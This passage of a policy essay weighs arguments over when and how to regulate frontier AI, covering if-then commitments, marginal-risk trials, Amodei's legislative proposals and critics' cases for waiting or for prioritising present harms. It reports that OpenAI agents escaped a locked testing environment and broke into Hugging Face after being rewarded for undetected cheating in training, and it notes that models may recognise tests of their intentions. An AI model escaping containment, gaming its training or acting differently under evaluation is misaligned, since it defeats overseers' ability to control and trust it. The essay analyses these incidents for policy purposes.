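*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal of this kind, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work, other developers would pause similar work, and all of them would resume only once adequate precautions were in place. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that leading laboratories should run such tests and 93% agreed that they should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The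 agreement is impressive, but it leaves open the hard question of how dangerous a capability must be to justify a pause.

Suppose a regulator and a developer want a trigger for biological weapons. They might agree on these terms, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

1. For the measurement, 100 volunteers without laboratory training try to produce a harmless microbe by methods similar to those a dangerous one would require. Half use the new model with its safeguards removed, and half use only a search engine. The difference in their success rates is an estimate of marginal risk, the risk the model adds beyond existing tools.
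2. The threshold is a success rate at least 20 percentage points higher in the group with the model.
3. If the result reaches the threshold, the developer tightens security around the model and does not release it until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards.
4. A laboratory that the regulator chooses, and that the developer does not pay directly, runs the trial and reports the result.

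Suppose that 12 of the 50 volunteers with the model succeed, and 5 of the 50 without it. The difference is 14 percentage points, so the developer says the model is below the threshold. But with groups this small, the 95% margin of error is about 14.5 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to 28. The regulator can reasonably reply that the test hasn't ruled out a difference of 20. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take more than eight times as many volunteers.

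More statistics might narrow this dispute, but the underlying disagreement is about the burden of proof. The developer may release the model if the commitment applies only when a trial finds a difference of at least 20 points, but has to wait if the commitment applies unless a trial rules out such a difference. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 in effect followed the second, stricter version. The parties have to choose a version before the trial, because afterwards each will know which one suits it.

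They can also disagree about whether the trial measured the right thing. The volunteers may have used the model badly, and better instructions or tools might have doubled their success. A second laboratory could repeat the work, but someone would have to decide whether the developer may sell the model in the meantime. Allowing sales would give the developer a reason to prolong the dispute, while banning them would give its competitors one. Setting a fixed deadline for the second result, and limiting access to vetted users until then, would weaken both incentives.

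There may be no good way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. A biology trial can use volunteers to compare a model with a search engine, but a model may recognise a test of its intentions. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports their fear that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. Their objection is strong against a rule that treats a passed test as proof of safety, but weaker against one that only uses a failed test as a reason to stop.

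### The powers people asked for in 2026

Like the nanotechnology researchers, the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July wanted the ability to act. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces most of their letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier. They wanted an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. The attraction is option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. People who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree that it should be possible.

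Dario Amodei's calls for regulation grew much faster. In 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws because, he says, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. This is close to the position of Casper and colleagues. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown how capable frontier models were at cyberattacks. He proposed a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Independent bodies would test the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a model with unacceptable risks.

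In September Amodei proposed three steps towards slower AI progress. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as some banks do with resident supervisors. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some coordination is legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step alone. Mowshowitz says evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

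The November essay contained the broadest powers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail:

- Companies would assess risks when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government bodies or accredited testers would examine models, and officials could stop training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
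- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Models that reached a certain level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, or officials could halt their training or deployment.

The powers over training and internal use are a significant addition. Axios reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a locked testing environment, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. The last principle is an if-then commitment written as a law, and it would require the same decisions about measurement and burden of proof as the biology trial.

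Casper and colleagues' argument supports only part of this programme. Risk assessments and resident evaluators are process rules, which a government can justify by saying it doesn't know enough about the risks. The waiting period and the power to halt training are substantive rules, so they need evidence. Amodei thinks there is such evidence in the Hugging Face break-in and the speed at which AI now improves AI. Someone who interprets these differently could still accept resident evaluators while rejecting the waiting period.

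Other critics found the programme too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told reporters that the proposed waits would still let the industry get "dangerously close" to full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist.

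Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked much of the essay but did not trust Anthropic to lobby for it. In October the company had circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) adds that the danger also had to be imminent. California uses similar numbers to define the risks companies must assess and report. A threshold that is reasonable for reporting can be much too high for blocking a model, because officials would have to foresee a disaster of that size before they could act. Bullock's scepticism seems fair until Anthropic backs a bill that contains the November powers.

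### Burden and overreach

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that their 15 measures would burden developers. They argue that requiring documents and protocols is far less burdensome than limiting what a company may build, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments.

This is convincing for the largest companies. It is less convincing for small ones, which have fewer people to share the paperwork. But a law can exempt them, as SB 53 does by placing its main duties on large frontier developers. Even some critics of regulation accept disclosure requirements. The newsletter Hyperdimensional has long warned against excessive state rules on AI, yet its *Be It Enacted* proposes that large developers disclose how they test for frontier risks and how they intend their models to behave.

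The burden is much more serious once a company needs permission to release a model. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called a plan for testing and approval before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted that models would wait in line, that China would win, and that incumbents would capture the regulator, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Amodei gives Sacks some support in his June essay. He recommends an aviation-style regulator for AI, but also complains that drug regulators typically take seven to eight years and assume too readily that new drugs will fail. A legal deadline for each test would meet part of the objection. But Sacks's complaint is about approval, and is not a reason to oppose a register or an incident report.

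The other objection is that information gathered under process rules will lead to heavier rules or more lawsuits. Casper and colleagues concede that this happens and can harm the industry. They reply that people would still have to decide on each further step, and that it would be strange to protect a democratic society from information about the products it uses.

The reply is right in principle but a little too optimistic about how legislatures work. They can act on alarm as well as evidence, and expanding an existing agency is easier than creating one. Amodei himself moved from supporting disclosure rules in 2025 to supporting powers over training in November 2026, as someone worried about overreach would have predicted. He would say that his views changed because the risks did. However, the events he cites are a model's abilities and a break-in, and he does not credit the transparency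 laws with revealing either. But New York weakened its RAISE Act, so rules do not always become stricter.

Congress may not get far either. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin sees signs of very large majorities for whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but he expects a strong standalone bill to struggle to win the 67 Senate votes needed to override a presidential veto.

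Legislators who fear overreach can also write limits into a process law. Hyperdimensional would combine its disclosure duties with a three-year period in which states could not pass certain kinds of AI law. That would give companies some certainty while the public learned from the disclosures. But if the first year's reports revealed something alarming, states could not respond with those kinds of law until the period ended.

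## The case for waiting for evidence

Few of those who want to wait for evidence deny that AI does harm now, and some have supported laws against that harm. They object to using it to justify rules for disasters that nobody has yet seen. Their reasons vary widely, and a rebuttal of one may not answer the others.

### What AI adds to existing dangers

Martin Casado invests for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies. His *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) argued that governments should depart from existing law only once they understand AI's marginal risk. Every new computer system already falls under policies that took decades to develop. Some attempts to go further failed, including proposals for encryption backdoors, which might have made everyone less secure. Rules for imagined dangers could waste effort in the same way.

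Phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords, show how someone might measure marginal risk, though the numbers here are invented. With a search engine and some old templates, a fraudster sends 100 emails in an hour. A spam filter stops half of them, and 12% of the people who receive the rest fall for the trick, so there are 6 victims. With a chatbot, the same fraudster sends 1,000 emails in an hour, and 15% of recipients fall for them. But the filter catches 90% of these mass-produced emails, so only 100 arrive and 15 people become victims. The marginal risk is the difference, 9 victims an hour. Measuring persuasiveness alone would show an increase of 3 percentage points, and counting emails alone would show a tenfold increase. If the next model's emails get past the filter half the time, 500 arrive and the marginal risk rises to 69 victims an hour.

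Even that jump probably wouldn't satisfy Casado, who reserves the term for a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy, as internet worms once did. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and colleagues, uses it more broadly to mean any additional risk that AI poses compared with existing technologies such as search engines. A large increase in an old crime counts under this definition, which seems right, because the extra victims lose just as much money.

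The result also depends on which existing tools officials use for comparison. If they compare each new model with the one before it, ten models in a row could each add 3 percentage points to a criminal's chance of success. None would reach a threshold of 5 points, although together they would add 30. Officials can avoid this by always comparing new models with, say, the tools available before chatbots. Loss of control is a harder case because earlier tools such as search engines cannot escape their operators, so a new model's marginal risk is the same as its total risk.

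Casado argued that the fears of 2024 had little to do with reality. Part of his evidence was that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years. That false alarm is still a good reason to distrust warnings about what a model might do. He also found no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 US presidential election. Nothing has overturned that finding, but it covers only one election and doesn't address fraud or sexual deepfakes.

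His third claim, that the newer models had minimal effects on security threats, no longer holds. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House asked Anthropic in spring 2026 not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently because of its cyber capabilities. In November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Much of the evidence that Casado asked for has therefore arrived for cyberattacks, while the evidence on biological weapons still comes mainly from tests.

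### Probabilities and legitimacy

The chance that AI will cause human extinction is much harder to measure than phishing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that nobody has a sound basis for estimating it, and that this limits what governments may do. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue from the principle that a liberal democracy should not restrict people because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. An official who forbids the release of an open-weight model therefore needs more than a hunch to justify the decision to the people who lose by it.

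A forecaster could try to justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. For asteroids, past cases and theory work well together. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, so scientists can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable record or theory for AI.

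Estimates of the risk must therefore rest on judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts and forecasters with strong track records spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

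Forecasters' past accuracy is little help in judging their estimates of rare catastrophes, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. If events of every probability are equally common, the two disagree about only 1% of them, and each error carries a tiny penalty. Their average scores therefore differ by roughly one part in 10,000, which chance easily hides. Telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

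Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust calculations that multiply a doubtful probability by an enormous loss. They compare them to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. This is a fair warning about Price's low bar. They don't recommend ignoring the risk, but they want policies that would be worth having even if it turned out to be negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader replied beneath the essay that they can hardly know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. The reader is right, but the objection doesn't defeat the rest of their argument, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. But that is itself a political principle, and someone who fears a catastrophe could reasonably reject it.

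Matthew Tokson, one of the three law professors who defended shared rules, answered them within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He points out that their principle would strike down a great deal of existing law, and that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. This is his best reply, because people contest the reasons for almost every regulation. The principle therefore needs some account of which restrictions are serious enough to trigger it.

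Tokson is less convincing when he recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He applies it only where the chance of catastrophe is more than trivial, so using it still requires an estimate of that chance. Maximin also favours restriction only if the worst outcome with restriction is less bad than the worst outcome without it, which is disputed.

He also argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by breaking it into parts that have precedents, estimating each part, and multiplying the results. One part is whether generally supercapable AI will appear, and machines already outperform people at chess and some kinds of combat. Existing systems have also behaved in ways their designers did not intend, such as one that was told to sort data quickly and deleted it all. Humans and invasive species have driven many less capable or displaced species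 to extinction.

The method is reasonable, but it can't produce a number precise enough to settle an argument about policy. Suppose the precedents lead a careful analyst to put the chance of supercapable AI at 30% to 90%, the chance that such an AI would be misaligned at 5% to 50%, and the chance that a misaligned one would cause extinction at 1% to 50%. The product is between 0.015% and 22.5%, a 1,500-fold range. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty about the parts spans several orders of magnitude.

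The precedents may also be the wrong ones, because the analyst needs to estimate the chance that a supercapable system would be misaligned, and the known examples come from weaker systems that people could correct. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They think analysts cannot even list the possible catastrophes, let alone assign them probabilities. Their criticism weakens Tokson's method, but it also weakens any confidence that a lack of past catastrophes means AI is safe.

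Tokson supports his numbers with a survey in which he says most AI experts gave a probability of at least 10%. The tournament's median of 3% suggests that such figures depend heavily on who answers and how. His decomposition is more useful as a research plan, since it identifies what new evidence would change the estimate. The 2024 claim that nobody had a defensible probability of extinction still holds.

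### Resilience

Uncertainty is sometimes a good reason to wait. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats catastrophic misalignment as a similar case, where research might show that the true risk is zero. The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Unlike the asteroid, AI is changing while researchers study it, because companies keep building new systems.

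Narayanan and Kapoor would use the time to build resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many actors have powerful AI by requiring licences or banning open-weight models. If a terrorist wants to make a pathogen, the main defence under nonproliferation is keeping the model away from him, and it fails once someone steals the model or trains an equivalent. A resilient society screens orders for synthetic DNA and tracks dangerous materials, so it has a chance of stopping him whether he learned the method from a chatbot, a website or a colleague.

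They also think nonproliferation creates its own dangers. If thousands of applications depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them, as the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s did. So they would not accept Tokson's assumption that the worst outcome is less bad with restriction than without it.

The resilience advocates' programme has much in common with the process rules that Casper and colleagues proposed. They expect early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements to help however AI develops. They also cautiously recommend open model releases and more competition, while admitting that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They think governments should be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. But nobody can recall an open-weight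 model, so governments could not reverse its release if later evidence counted against it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor give three signs of what they call extraordinary intervention: the government acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. They argue that the more of these signs apply, the stronger the justification has to be. They recall that in the 1990s US officials tried to restrict encryption because criminals could use it. The government eventually gave up most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

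By Narayanan and Kapoor's test, the White House's request about Mythos was fairly extraordinary. Transformer reports that it had no specific legal basis or defined threshold, and quotes a former Trump adviser who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against such improvisation, but the absence of a law made it more likely, and companies faced restrictions even without legislation.

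The other difficulty is that resilience places no direct costs on AI companies, so schools, hospitals, power companies and taxpayers have to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government's record has been underwhelming, and blame its general difficulty in passing laws and coordinating agencies. Their argument for resilience is a strong reason to spend on defences, but a much weaker reason to reject restrictions in a country that has not built those defences. The argument is also stronger for human attackers than for a system that has escaped control.

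### The wrong target

In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that a government should make a compelling case that a technology would do serious harm before stopping them. One reason for this default is that legislators who act early have to guess what they are regulating. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a law that labels all of insurance "high-risk", which would place the same duties on software that reads scanned forms as on software that rejects claims.

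California's SB 1047 became the main test of this argument. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write plans to prevent catastrophes and submit them to the state attorney general. The attorney general could have held developers liable for some harms. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

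Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that regulating models by their size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

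Newsom wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that developers must adopt safety protocols. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill mainly required companies that spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow such protocols.

Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, but that supports a wider law at least as well as it supports no law. His point about high-risk settings applies well to hiring and lending, where the harm depends on how someone uses the system, but poorly to weapons, because a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous in any setting. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, disputed that the dangers it addressed were hypothetical. He told KQED that people were already trying to do the kinds of harm it covered, and that the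 question was whether AI would make it easier.

Newsom acted on his demand for evidence, so it was more than an excuse. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he asked the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others for a science-based analysis of frontier models. A year later he signed the narrower SB 53. The new law also puts its main duties on large developers, though size had not become a better measure of danger. Newsom could accept an imprecise target more easily when the duties were mostly to disclose information.

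SB 53 is probably the best example of waiting that worked. California lost a year and got a law that companies found easier to accept. But by November 2026 the state was considering emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement two years earlier, so if California needs one now, the veto of that bill delayed it.

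### Who gains from a rule

David Sacks charged that Amodei's November plan amounted to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator or shapes the rules to suit itself. As VandeHei and Allen report, he argued that testing and evaluation are fixed costs that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb but a business with many small custom models cannot. A $2 million audit, for example, would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 40% for one that earns $5 million.

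Capture can also work through the people who do the inspecting. An opinion column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), claims that Anthropic's investors fund the nonprofits that would advise a new agency, and objects that Amodei himself named METR, an AI evaluation group, as a possible evaluator. It cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines and did not approve a single new major carrier in 40 years. The suspicion that companies ask for what suits them has some independent support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal from OpenAI and found that it specified preemption, the power of federal law to override state laws, in far more detail than how anyone would measure risk or who would assess it.

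Amodei rejects the idea that regulation must concentrate power, which he called a false choice in an exchange on X. According to Lawfare, he has repeatedly asked legislators to exempt smaller companies that do not operate at the frontier. A size threshold does this and answers most of the argument about fixed costs. However, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it had such a threshold. Exempting small developers leaves small dangerous models unregulated, but removing the exemption gives big companies an advantage. People who argue for waiting often object to both outcomes, even though any fix for one makes the other worse.

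The possibility that companies will capture their inspectors is a better reason for caution, and it supports specific safeguards. A government could choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on the industry, and bar them from accepting other money from the companies they evaluate. A rule can also help Anthropic and still reduce catastrophic risk, so its supporters' motives don't settle whether it is a good rule.

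Those who favor waiting also fear that mistaken early rules will last. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to the airline industry until Congress deregulated it in 1978. But the US relaxed its controls on encryption, and New York weakened its RAISE Act. These cases are too few to show how often early rules become permanent, and the wider history of regulated technologies is a better guide.

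As an alternative, Sacks told Amodei and Altman in a September post that they could slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He added that the companies would face huge product liability after a damaging cyberattack and that customers already avoid unpredictable models (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). Anthropic has since provided a partial example by delaying the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, though no law required it.

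Under liability, legislators do not have to predict what will cause harm, and the economist Joshua Gans has built models that favour it over early rules in some conditions. The EU is extending liability with strict product liability rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But liability works badly for the largest harms. Kolt expects developers to escape most of the social cost of what they build. If a company worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, its owners could lose at most 5% of that amount, so they would have too little reason to prevent it. A pause by one company also leaves its rivals free to continue.

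### Familiar dangers and existing law

Some people would wait because they think the necessary laws and defences already exist. The Advocates for Self-Government's *Freedom First* argues that fraud statutes cover deception by AI and that civil rights law prohibits discrimination whether a person or a machine commits it. US agencies applied existing rules to predictive software in hiring, credit and housing for years before ChatGPT, according to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025). The paper adds that enforcing the law against generative AI will take new tools, because officials designed the current ones for predictive software.

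A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal applies similar reasoning to catastrophic risk. Its two authors have spent much of their careers disputing apocalyptic claims about the environment. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones, and the remedies are more readily available and less sweeping than alarmists expect.

They explain the Hugging Face break-in by ordinary causes. During training, the agents had sometimes cheated without anyone noticing, and the training process rewarded them for it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured test environment, and turned off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. They argue that every prominent incident has involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits, as test pilots push a prototype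 aircraft. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't support leaving the law unchanged. The agents broke into a real company's systems, so the harm wasn't confined to the test. Rules could address each cause the essay identifies, such as the security of the test environment or the monitoring of training. The comparison with aircraft supports regulation, because aviation authorities regulate test flights too.

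The Breakthrough Journal essay accepts that AI brings real risks that governments have to deal with, and argues that the debate has neglected plausible catastrophes in favour of human extinction. It cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although hundreds of millions of people might die. The essay argues that this outcome is terrible enough to prevent. Laws that define a catastrophe as 50 deaths also cover disasters far short of extinction, so on this point the essay is closer to the frontier safety bills than to their critics.

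People who are sceptical of catastrophic risk can still support new laws to protect present victims. According to a Jotwell review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work, their argument does not extend to laws on current harms such as deepfakes. Newsom made the same distinction, signing more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the month before his veto.

### From a high standard to a search for evidence

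*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* made the most moderate case for waiting. Seventeen researchers, including Narayanan and Li, published it on 24 September 2024, five days before Newsom's veto. Its central condition was that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard, because otherwise a major law might do more harm than good.

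Most of the document is about getting that evidence. Bommasani and colleagues wanted research on models' marginal risk in areas from scams to biological weapons, reports of how people misuse models after release, and possibly a register of capable models. They expected much riskier models in the near future and asked for an early warning system as soon as possible. They also proposed drawing up a shared blueprint of if-then commitments. They complained that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in US and EU policy, and that complaint still seems fair.

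In July 2025 the same 17 people and three others returned to the subject in *Science*, with a different emphasis. They argued that governments should not stay idle while the evidence is incomplete, because policy can produce evidence. They warned that industries had used calls for better evidence to delay action, as tobacco companies did by exaggerating the doubts in inconclusive studies. They recommended incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure by large companies, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. Researchers who test a chatbot's safeguards by trying to get around them usually break the company's terms of service, and risk losing access or being sued.

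This is close to the position of Casper and colleagues, who had criticised the demand for a high standard of evidence. Both groups now want governments to require or encourage disclosure, testing and incident reports before anyone has proved that a catastrophe is likely. But the *Science* article often proposes incentives where Casper and colleagues would impose duties, and it says less about giving regulators direct access to companies' systems.

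The larger disagreement is over substantive rules, which Casper and colleagues would sometimes adopt without full evidence. Bommasani and colleagues wanted strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy, but did not define that term or say how strong the evidence must be. A 60-day wait before a company uses a new model to build its successor is a much smaller commitment than a permanent ban, and ought to need less evidence. Their blueprint could have settled such questions in advance, but in 2025 they still described the link between evidence and action as future work. Without that link, a legislature that adopts their standard cannot tell whether the Hugging Face break-in is enough evidence to justify the 60-day wait.

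## The case for putting present harms first, and whether attention is divided

Some opponents of rules for future catastrophic risks want governments to act now to help the people AI is already harming. They make a moral claim, that present harms deserve priority, and an empirical one, that talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from those harms. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, present victims might deserve to come first even if talk of catastrophe takes nothing away from them.

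### The claim of known victims

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) responded within three days to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. In DAIR's statement, the people who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants under automated border surveillance and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering models' outputs.

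The best argument for putting present harms first is that a duty to stop harming someone is usually stronger than a duty to guard against an accident that may never happen. A company that exploits workers is already wronging them. But the same company would also be responsible for the accident, so the force of the argument depends largely on how likely the accident is.

In the Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that extinction caused by a rogue superintelligent AI is possible but very unlikely. They argued that such a system would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, and that people could intervene at each step towards automation, which would serve as a "checkpoint". They compared the risk to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but gets relatively little money.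 They were willing to let some research continue, and objected only to making extinction by AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

A checkpoint is useful only if someone monitors it and has the authority to act. Anyone who relies on checkpoints therefore has reason to want some of the monitoring and emergency powers that supporters of early institutions propose. Richards and colleagues also accepted that flawed AI well short of superintelligence could kill millions of people, for example through an automated nuclear system. Their argument works much better against the extinction statement than against a law like SB 53, whose threshold for catastrophe is far lower.

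A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price, who held that even a small chance of disaster should be taken seriously, doubted that the editors had the expertise to dismiss this one. His objection is a good answer to that advice, but it doesn't show how a government should divide its budget.

The moral case for putting present harms first is strongest when the people who bear those harms have little say in which risks count. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this complaint for the global South, criticising a focus on "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also warns against downplaying existential risks entirely. Giving present victims strong priority still seems compatible with spending some money on preparing for catastrophe, just as countries prepare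 for pandemics before they have cured existing diseases.

### The distraction argument

The critics describe several ways talk of catastrophe could hurt present victims. According to the *Nature* editorial, the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. DAIR added that inflated language leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the machine instead of its builders. Richards and colleagues emphasised that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers have limited time.

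Rules can also conflict. Richards and colleagues gave the example of limits on open model releases, which might help prevent a system from escaping control but could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. They claimed that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms, while "the converse is not true". That seems wrong if attention is scarce, because an hour a legislator spends on hiring software is an hour not spent on pathogens.

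Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned these complaints into a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, helps companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

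Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards future AI risks. Executives are prominent in the debate, but executives were also prominent in debates over tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played risks down. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of future risks. They also rejected the premise that attention to future risks always comes at the expense of present harms, though they conceded that some distraction could occur. Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

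They show that the critics had not proved their case, but a few examples cannot show that distraction is rare. The veto is weaker evidence than it looks because legislators had already spent months on the bill. One of the seven philosophers and researchers, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter.

The claim about regulation looks weaker now than when it was made. In the 2026 campaign, Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe more than most companies, gave about $40 million to groups linked to Public First, a network that supports stricter rules, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). Critics can still suspect regulatory capture, but the warnings have been used to argue for regulation as well as for investment.

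### What headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 British participants in the second study. Each person saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions on one subject, which was existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in style.

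Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes ("capability"), how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the table gives adjusted p-values that allow for this. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

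| Rating | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
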